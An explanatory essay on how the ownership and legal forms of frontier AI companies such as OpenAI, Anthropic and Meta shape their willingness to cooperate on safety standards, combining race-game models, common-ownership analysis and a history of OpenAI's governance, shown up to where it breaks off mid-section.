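# How the ownership of frontier AI companies affects their cooperation on safety standards

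## Who owns the leading AI companies, and what they would have to agree on

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are about ten, most in the United States and a few in China, and they compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. Several have warned that the technology could do serious harm and said that developers should follow some common rules for testing and releasing it.

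Ownership varies widely among the leading AI companies. A charity appoints the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A trust whose trustees own no shares elects most of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Founders outvote everybody else at Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent, Alphabet, while Microsoft and Amazon are ordinary listed companies with no controlling owner. These differences could make it easier or harder for the companies to cooperate on safety. Cooperation matters because caution at a single company may achieve very little. As the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), if one developer builds something catastrophic, everyone suffers, however careful the other developers were.

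### Profits and votes

A share usually carries both economic rights, which are a claim on profits, and control rights, which are the power to vote, appoint directors or block decisions. In most companies, a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of both, but companies don't have to arrange it that way.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year, and its founder holds 10% of the economic rights and 51% of the votes. Giving the founder's shares ten votes each is more than enough to produce this majority, since 100 such shares carry 1,000 votes, against 900 for the other 900 shares. If a safety-testing programme would cost $100 million a year, the founder can approve it alone and gives up $10 million, while the other shareholders give up $90 million and cannot stop it. The founder can also refuse it alone, but if the company then earns an extra $100 million by shipping sooner, the founder receives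 only $10 million of that. Because the founder loses little money by being cautious and gains little by being reckless, the founder's non-financial goals affect the decision more than they would in a company where votes are proportional to economic rights.

Anthropic has separated votes from profits about as far as possible. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, one special share held by its seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Another class of shares, held mostly by business partners, has a full claim on profits but no votes.

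### The forms of ownership

The default structure is an ordinary corporation, whose shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share. The directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. How far this forces them to put profit before safety is disputed. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors are supposed to favor shareholder returns when the two conflict, although courts give managers a good deal of discretion. The legal scholar Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, considers the worry overstated because directors can defend most safety spending as good for the company's long-term value, and judges rarely second-guess them.

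A public-benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Like any other company, it can raise money from investors with no cap on their returns.

In a capped-profit company, investors can receive only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and a nonprofit gets the rest. OpenAI had this form from 2019 until 2025, when it abolished the cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes a cap of 100 times the original investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion.

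Weiss doubts that such caps restrain the investors who matter most. Big technology companies often fund AI developers to get early access to models or a large customer for their data centres, rather than a return on shares. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. That figure is revenue, not profit, but a cap on returns from Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would not have limited any of it.

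A controlling nonprofit is a charity that appoints the board of a for-profit company, whatever share of the profits it owns. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, appoints every director of OpenAI's business and can replace any of them at any time, though it held only 26% of the equity in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The Foundation still has a large financial interest in the company, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A slowdown that hurt OpenAI's share price would reduce that value. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, hold no stake in Anthropic.

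A founder-controlled listed company sells shares to the public while its founder keeps most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Stock exchanges call such a business a "controlled company" and excuse it from some of their rules on independent directors.

State shareholding means that a government owns part of a company. The stake may be passive, like a pension fund's, or it may be a golden share, which lets the government veto specified decisions but may give it almost no claim on profits.

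These forms overlap. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects most of its board, and the founders' special share also makes it a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules.

### What a public-benefit corporation has to do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs, and the status can sound like a binding promise. It binds them rather loosely.

Delaware's statute requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A director who is well informed and has no personal conflict satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Nearly any decision a board is likely to make about AI safety would meet this standard. For example, directors could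 probably join an industry testing scheme or reject it as too slow and expensive without breaking the law.

Only shareholders can sue the directors to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic charged $83 a share in November 2026, so $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at that price, which an ordinary investment fund can easily afford. OpenAI is not listed, so the 2% rule applies, and at its October 2025 valuation a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. Users and the general public cannot sue, though the benefit is supposed to be for them. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders every two years on how it has pursued the benefit, but it need not publish the report. Since 2020 an ordinary majority vote has been enough to give up public benefit status, unless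 the company's charter requires more.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and quietly ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. A year later, xAI was still describing itself as one in court.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can treat the public benefit as a pretext and that the law will do little to stop it. They see more promise in changing who chooses the directors, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, because that shifts actual power. Weiss is less hopeful about this approach. Whoever supplies a company's money, computing power or star engineers has influence over it that no charter records, and an independent director may give in to them rather than let the company fail. Independent directors may also know too little about the technology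 to notice a danger that the founders would have caught. Both arguments seem right within their limits. The power to elect the board is the best formal guide to who decides, but it doesn't show how much the directors depend on these suppliers or how well they understand the technology.

### Who owns what in December 2026

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Largest economic holders | Listed? |
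|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a controlling nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | Microsoft (27%) and the Foundation (26%) in October 2025, before later funding; SoftBank about 13% | No |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' share has 50.1% of the votes for the rest | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, both without votes | Yes, since November 2026 |
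| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Fund managers; Page and Brin | Yes (Alphabet) |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with over half of the votes | Zuckerberg (under 15%); fund managers | Yes |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Musk | Yes, since June 2026 |
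| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, one vote a share | Fund managers | Yes |
| Amazon | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, one vote a share | Jeff Bezos; fund managers | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | Private company | Shareholders, under private agreements | Founders; the chip-equipment maker ASML (about 11% in September 2025) | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang and his affiliates | No |
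| Alibaba (China) | Ordinary company | Shareholders, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Widely spread | Yes, New York and Hong Kong |
| Z.ai (China) | Ordinary company | Shareholders | Founders and early investors, state funds among them | Yes, Hong Kong, since January 2026 |

The entries for private companies are the least certain, since such companies publish little about their shareholders.

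Anthropic's entry is the newest. Anthropic (2026) announced the price of its offering on 18 November, with trading due to start the next day. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trust has a majority on the board, but the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, as Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing.

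OpenAI may be next to list. It filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), but by September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking about listing in 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Its owners' stakes are changing in the meantime. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has now invested $64.6 billion and holds about 13%, according to a Chinese news item on its results (每经网, 2026, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*). Microsoft's and the Foundation's stakes have probably both fallen below their 2025 levels.

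Several of these companies own stakes in one another. At the offer price in Anthropic's IPO, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, according to figures from the final prospectus cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares, and it would own 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted them all. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, bought stock in OpenAI's rival Anthropic in a private sale alongside the public offering, and develops its own models.

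Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they have plenty of the informal power that Weiss describes. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or manage.

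These cross-holdings could help or hurt safety. Google has a claim on a little over 13 cents of every dollar of profit Anthropic earns, so it gains only about 87 cents when its Gemini models take a dollar of profit from Claude. This gives Google a mild reason to race less hard. But Google also loses money if anything slows Anthropic down, including a safety agreement.

### Three kinds of cooperation

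"Cooperating on safety" can mean at least three things, and they ask for very different sacrifices from an owner.

The first thing the companies would have to agree on is common standards, meaning the same tests for dangerous capabilities, the same thresholds for acting on the results, and perhaps the same outside auditors. Meeting these standards takes money and some time. The largest companies would probably spend little on them compared with what they spend on computing, and no company would fall behind if every competitor did the same. An owner who cares only about profit could agree to that, especially if it prevented a scandal or a stricter law. Small developers are more likely to object, because an audit costs about the same for any company and would take a larger share of Mistral's budget than of Alphabet's.

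Sharing information takes less money. A company might warn competitors about a way around a model's safeguards, an attempted theft or an accident in testing. But doing so can give away secrets, since an account of how a safeguard failed can reveal how the model works, and customers may also hear of the failure. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators know that rivals who talk regularly about safety could also discuss prices and release dates. Cross-holdings add a further complication. Anthropic acknowledges that the cloud companies that sell Claude can see its prices and commercial terms, and that they may learn things about its operations that help their own models. A third company might reasonably wonder whether a confidential warning to Anthropic would reach those cloud companies.

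Joint restraint is by far the hardest to agree on. The companies would agree to pause, or not to train or release models beyond some point, and whichever company is ahead may lose its lead. That lead is a large part of what shareholders have paid for. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, which is hard to justify unless buyers expect it to stay near the front. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can also look very much like a cartel to a competition authority. Each company must also believe that the others will stop. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

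Control rights ought to matter most for restraint. The founder in the example, who holds 51% of the votes, can promise a pause and carry it out against the wishes of people who own 90% of the profits, but can break the promise just as easily. A board that answers to scattered shareholders would find a pause harder, since the shareholders could vote the directors out. A charity or a trust has the formal power to order a pause and no shareholders who could remove its board, but it still needs investors to keep funding the company and engineers to keep working there.

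### Why the question is hard to answer

This reasoning is plausible but hard to test. The table has only eleven companies, and they differ in size, business, country and leadership as well as ownership. Many of these differences also overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two with a charity or a trust over the board, are also the two large American developers whose main business is selling AI models, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Alphabet and Meta have controlling founders, and both earn most of their money from advertising. Microsoft and Amazon have neither a controlling founder nor a charity or trust over the board, and both run enormous cloud businesses. If Anthropic signs a safety pledge and Meta does not, the reason could be Anthropic's trust, the companies' different customers, or the opinions of Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg.

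Weiss, writing for ECGI, a corporate-governance research network, declined to draw general conclusions from OpenAI's and Anthropic's record because two firms are too few. He also suggested that their structures may work better for advertising a commitment to safety than for enforcing one. Even if the commitment is sincere, the structures may be a result of it rather than its cause. The people who invented a trust or a profit cap were already worried about AI, and they might have cooperated just as readily through an ordinary corporation.

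Studying one company before and after a change of ownership helps separate the effect of ownership from those of country and business, which stay roughly the same. There are a few such cases: xAI gave up its benefit status in 2024, OpenAI removed its profit caps in 2025, and Anthropic has just taken on public shareholders. Even these cases don't fully isolate the effect of ownership. OpenAI changed its form partly to raise capital, and a company that needs so much capital may well treat its rivals differently regardless of its charter.

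## What models of safety races predict when owners differ

In a model, researchers can change what one company's owners want while holding everything else constant, which they can't do in the real industry. Very few of the people who model AI races had ownership in mind, but it fits into their equations fairly easily, and the results are sometimes unexpected.

### A race in which safety costs speed

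Much of this work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. When μ is small, skill has little effect on who wins, and a team can greatly improve its chances by taking fewer precautions.

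A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Ownership affects the race through e. Shareholders whose investment becomes worthless if a rival wins have an e close to 1. A charity that exists to benefit humanity should have a low e, as should an investor with equal stakes in every team.

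In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more.

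With two teams, μ = 0.5 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of only 0.25, so the probability of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity reduces that probability to 50%, and at e = 0.25 it falls to zero. Adding teams raises it, to 80% for five teams with e = 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase risk. In the two-team example with e = 1, the risk rises from 75% to 83% if the teams learn how skilled they are. This counts against having AI companies tell each other more, but later work qualifies the finding. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut more corners when they learn that they are close. The information in these models is about who is ahead, not about safety problems such as a broken safeguard.

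### One careful company

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, and only mention in a footnote that it could vary. If owners differ, it has to vary, and the two-team case is easy enough to solve. Keep μ at 0.5, and let one team have e = 1 and the other e = 0. (If d is the difference between their safety levels, the two balancing conditions reduce to 6d² − 4d + 0.5 = 0, and the usable solution is d = 1/6.)

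The team that doesn't mind losing chooses a safety level of 0.75. It doesn't go higher because more caution would mainly increase its less careful rival's chance of winning. The rival is as hostile as before, but it raises its safety level from 0.25 to 0.58 because it is now the likely winner and has more to lose from an accident. The probability of disaster falls from 75% to 38%. So one company with unusual owners can make both companies safer, but it wins only 22% of the time.

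In most newer models, one company's caution can spread. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. A government-backed developer that put safety first could have a similar effect.

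Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how far one lab's caution spreads to its rivals. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. When they race, each uses 50%, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the probability is 6%. If only one lab adopts the rule's pace, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Rivals may even respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize for winning is small compared with what each lab keeps simply by surviving.

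In Gan's model, labs race for two reasons, and different owners might weaken different ones. Each lab wants the prize, and each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates for the industry. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If each lab still wanted the prize but counted all the danger it creates for the industry, the probability would fall only to 33%. This suggests that, when the starting risk is 75%, owners who don't mind losing would reduce the risk more than owners who worry about the damage. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, the owners who worry about the damage reduce it more. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and I would not use them to rank owners.

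### Hold or Skip

A race model treats caution as something each team chooses alone, so modeling agreements requires a different kind of game. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes two companies that each either cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. Cooperation becomes more likely if each company trusts the other, if both gain a lot from cooperating, and if both suffer when neither cooperates. It is also more likely if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by defecting while the other cooperates.

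Some invented numbers show how ownership changes such a game. Two companies must each decide whether to Hold to a costly safety standard or Skip it. A company's profit depends on both choices:

| | Rival holds | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds | 6 | 1 |
| Company skips | 7 | 3 |

Each skip also does 5 units of harm to outsiders. A company gives that harm a weight, w, which is 0 for a purely commercial company and 1 for a company that treats the harm as its own loss.

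If the rival holds, holding is worth 6 and skipping is worth 7 − 5w, so the company holds when w is above 0.2. If the rival skips, holding is worth 1 and skipping is worth 3 − 5w, so the company holds only when w is above 0.4. The harm from the rival's skip is the same whatever the company chooses, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A company with w below 0.2 therefore always skips. A company with w between 0.2 and 0.4 is a conditional holder, which holds only if its rival does. A company with w above 0.4 is an unconditional holder, which holds whatever its rival does.

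Two commercial companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both skip and earn 3 each, though both would prefer 6. Two conditional holders are in a stag hunt, a game in which both holding and both skipping are stable, and Askell and colleagues consider it the easier problem to solve. A conditional holder holds if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold is above 2 − 5w. A modest difference in what owners care about can therefore greatly reduce how sure a company must be of its rival, from 75% at w = 0.25 to 25% at w = 0.35.

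Companies can also be conditional holders out of pure self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. When the risk is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, but the firms can still keep pace with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses, which a higher w represents here. Ownership should therefore matter most for harms that fall on other people, since even a selfish company has reason to avoid its own ruin.

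### Who can make a deal with whom

Suppose a commercial company (w = 0) faces a conditional holder. Without a deal, the commercial company skips, the conditional holder skips in response, and each earns 3. A binding deal to hold would give the commercial company 6, so it should sign.

Now suppose the commercial company faces an unconditional holder. It can skip and earn 7, because its rival will hold anyway. A deal would give it only 6, so it refuses. The more conscientious rival has less bargaining power because everyone knows it will hold.

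The effect on outsiders depends on whether binding deals are possible. If they are not, outsiders are better off with the unconditional holder, because there is one skip and 5 units of harm rather than two skips and 10. If they are, outsiders are better off with the conditional holder, because its deal with the commercial company reduces the harm to zero.

The unconditional holder has two ways around this. First, it can pay the commercial company to hold. With w = 0.5, the holder gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 without a deal and 6 with one, so it could give the commercial company 2 and both would be better off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests something similar for treaties between states, where a country that is behind could offer concessions to get the leader to join. Second, the holder can promise to hold only if its rival does, which is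 roughly how Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position on slowing down. But the promise gives it bargaining power only if it would really skip when its rival does, and if the rival skips anyway, outsiders suffer 10 units of harm instead of 5.

Differences of this kind have so far received little attention in formal work on AI agreements. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the players are alike and leaves differences in how much they would lose from ruin to future research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives its two governments different payoffs, and the most that either will give up to verify a deal is the difference between its payoffs from cooperating and racing. By that measure, the commercial company would give up a payoff of up to 3 to verify a deal with a conditional holder and nothing to verify one with an unconditional holder. In that paper's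 game, however, both governments race if there is no deal, so neither is an unconditional holder.

Deals also take work to set up. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) lists agreeing how to share intellectual property, drafting terms without revealing secrets, and building a way to check compliance. It concludes that direct cooperation between labs isn't currently worthwhile. In the example, the commercial company would be deterred if setting up the deal reduced its payoff by more than 3.

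### What a penalty changes

Suppose skipping now carries a penalty of 1.5, through a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. If the commercial company's rival holds, the company earns 6 by holding and 5.5 by skipping. If the rival skips, the company earns 1 by holding and 1.5 by skipping. The penalty makes it a conditional holder, as a w of 0.3 would.

Two commercial companies could still both skip, each because it expects the other to. But the same penalty makes any company with w above 0.1 hold whatever the other does, because the penalty adds to its concern for outsiders. The commercial company then holds too, without a deal or any trust. So a fine too small to guarantee that two commercial companies hold can be enough if one company's owners care even slightly about outsiders. A penalty above 2 would make every company hold, regardless of ownership.

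The penalty has to apply to whatever the companies are racing over. Gan makes this point about the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to only 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

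### When competitors share an owner

Common ownership, in which the same investor owns shares in several competitors, can also link companies directly. Suppose that the commercial company ignores outsiders but counts its rival's profit with a weight λ. If the rival holds, holding is worth 6 + 6λ and skipping is worth 7 + λ, so the company holds when λ is above 0.2. If the rival skips, the company holds only when λ is above 0.5. Shared owners can thus lead a company to hold even when it ignores outsiders, but only because the standard raises the companies' combined profit in this example. If the standard protected outsiders but lowered that combined profit, shared owners would have no reason to want it.

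*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) gives a formula for λ as a fraction. The numerator is the sum, over all shareholders, of each one's control over the company multiplied by their share of the rival. The denominator is the same sum with their share of the company in place of their share of the rival. Under "proportional control", an investor with 5% of the shares has 5% of the control.

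If an investor holds 5% of each company, the size of some proposed government stakes, and the two companies have different owners for the remaining 95%, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and the denominator is 0.0025 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. λ is then about 0.003, far too small to change anything. The shared investor would need a third of each company to raise λ to 0.2.

But the result depends heavily on who owns the rest. If 950 people with 0.1% each replace the 95% owner, the same 5% stake produces a λ of about 0.72. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, warns that economists still don't know how ownership translates into control. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, point out that proportional control doesn't give full control even to someone with 51% of the votes. They prefer an index of how often a shareholder's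 votes would decide an election. By that index, the 95% owner has all the control and λ is zero. Likewise, the big fund managers' holdings in Meta's competitors have no influence on Meta, because Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes. Microsoft has no controlling owner to prevent such influence.

A company's own stake in a competitor has a simpler effect because it doesn't depend on votes. The weight Google gives Anthropic's profits (λ) is about 0.13. Amazon's is about 0.15, and would exceed 0.2 if it converted all its notes into shares. Anthropic has no corresponding reason to give weight to Google's or Amazon's profits.

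The best-known evidence that common ownership affects behavior comes from airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, compared American air routes over time and found that ticket prices rose where competing airlines came to share more owners. The pattern held when they used only the ownership changes caused by a merger of two large investors. Critics objected that the study's measure of common ownership depends on the airlines' market shares, which depend on prices. Azar and Vives used a measure based on λ instead and still found higher prices where airlines shared owners. However, prices were lower where the airlines' owners also held shares in other industries, and ownership by the three largest fund managers lowered prices overall.

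That last finding could matter for AI in two opposite ways. A fund that owns shares across the whole economy would lose money if AI damaged other companies, which gives it something like a positive w. Azar and Vives cite research finding that such investors persuaded oil companies to adopt carbon targets. But the same fund would profit if cheap, capable AI reached its other companies sooner, so it might want AI developers to go faster.

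### Can a charter be read as a number?

These predictions assume that a company has a weight w and that its managers act on it. A company's legal form is a poor guide to its w. Delaware law sets no weights for public-benefit corporations, so their w could be almost anything. A controlling charity might be expected to have a high w, but the OpenAI Foundation also has its stake in OpenAI to protect.

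The split between votes and profits is easier to put into the model. Suppose that the founder described earlier, with 51% of the votes and 10% of the profits, minds a unit of harm to outsiders as much as losing 0.03 units of personal income. If the rival holds, skipping earns the company 1 more, of which the founder gets 0.1. The 5 units of harm bother the founder as much as losing 0.15, so the founder holds. A sole owner with the same conscience would get the full 1 and skip. In effect, w is 0.3 for the founder and 0.03 for the sole owner. The split magnifies every other personal motive too. A founder who badly wants to beat a particular rival would bear only 10% of any profit the company lost by trying.

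Inferring w from what a company does makes the theory impossible to test, because a company that holds is then assumed to have a high w and a company that skips a low one.

Managers and staff also have their own values. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies seek only profit, but they call this "clearly an abstraction" and worry that the assumption could become self-fulfilling. But owners seem able to influence managers, at least sometimes. Azar and Vives take no position on how, though possible routes include private pressure, executive pay and shared directors.

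Competitive position may matter more than differences in ownership. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race, choosing between safe and unsafe development, and players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave the same way, a company with an admirable charter may still neglect safety when it is behind.

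Similarly, in the original race model, when everyone's skill is known, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by the second team's e. If a leader that wants to win were any more careful, the second team would be tempted to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if the second team has e = 1, and 0.6 if it has e = 0.5. A company's caution may therefore depend on who owns its closest competitor as well as on who owns the company itself.

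## OpenAI's charter: from capped profit to a nonprofit in control

Most public-benefit corporations let their directors decide how much weight to give safety. OpenAI's directors have less freedom, at least on paper, because the company's charter bars them from considering shareholders' profits when they decide a safety question, and a charity can replace them. OpenAI reached this arrangement after ten years, two changes of legal form and one abandoned plan, and its obligations towards competitors changed during that time.

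### A charity that needed more money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, which has no shareholders to claim its profits. Its founding certificate committed it to seek to open-source its technology for the public's benefit, where applicable. Open-sourcing shares a developer's safety methods with every competitor, but also its capabilities.

OpenAI soon moved away from openness. In the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, it said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It also promised to cooperate with other research and policy institutions, and to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

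By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would never pay for frontier models, so they set up a capped-profit company under the charity. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the company's operating agreement, which all its investors and employees saw. Under this agreement, the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" in every decision, including those unrelated to safety.

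OpenAI's investors bought a share of the profits but no power over the board. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned a small company that controlled the business, and Microsoft had only a minority economic interest. The nonprofit's board could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover technology beyond that point.

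### What the cap did to an investor's incentives

Take an early investor whose $10 million could return at most $1 billion under the 100-times cap, and suppose that a common safety standard would cut OpenAI's profits by 20%. Its cost to this investor depends on how well OpenAI does:

| Profits due on the stake before any cap | Investor's return with the cap | Nonprofit's excess | Cost of the standard to the investor, with the cap | Cost without the cap |
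|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | None | $80 million | $80 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | None | $600 million |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion | None | $4 billion |

The cap matters only if OpenAI does extremely well, because a capped investor then has no financial reason to resist the standard.

A cap also makes gambling less attractive to investors. Suppose an investor's stake has a 10% chance of returning $20 billion if the company races, a 60% chance of returning $1.5 billion if it follows the standard, and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, racing returns $2 billion on average and following the standard returns $900 million. With returns capped at $1 billion, those averages fall to $100 million and $600 million. Lifting the cap would therefore lead this investor to oppose the standard instead of supporting it.

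OpenAI has grown so much that an investor who put in $10 million in 2019 would probably have reached the cap of 100 times, or $1 billion. In September 2026 the company was seeking at least $30 billion of new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. At that valuation, 0.07% of the company is worth $1 billion, and the investor would probably still own more than that after later dilution.

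### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors voted to remove him, and the other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. No investor had a vote, and the directors had the legal right to dismiss him.

After the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of the employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

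During those five days the directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, and Dario Amodei turned them down, according to press reports at the time. A board that answered to shareholders would be very unlikely to consider a merger in the middle of such a crisis, but the nonprofit's directors were free to do so because they had no fiduciary duty to investors. The merger would have been worth little, though, if nearly everybody at OpenAI had gone to Microsoft.

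The episode supports Weiss's argument about the informal power of a company's suppliers and staff, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The directors did not accuse Altman of breaking a particular safety rule, and they explained themselves badly, so the staff had little reason to take their side. A board that stopped a dangerous release and published its reasons might have more support.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

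In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. According to the Future of Life Institute, the business would have become a public-benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for shares and spent the proceeds on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment. The new corporation's directors would have had the same loose balancing duty as those of any other Delaware PBC. They could still have joined a common safety standard, but the nonprofit could not have replaced them if they refused.

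OpenAI could not do this alone because it had begun as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also looking at the plan. Not For Private Gain, a group of researchers, lawyers and former employees, urged both attorneys general to intervene.

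On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave way and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. This is probably the clearest case in which a frontier company's legal form changed what its leaders did, and the form mattered because a public official could enforce it. By contrast, almost nobody had noticed when Musk's xAI ended its status as a benefit corporation, and no official had stopped it.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Frazier that the reversal had "little impact" on the critics' concerns because the new company would still lack an enforceable duty to put the public's interest over profits. Over the next five months, the attorneys general restored part of that duty.

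### What the Foundation can do now

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC). The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before, and in a similar statement from Delaware.

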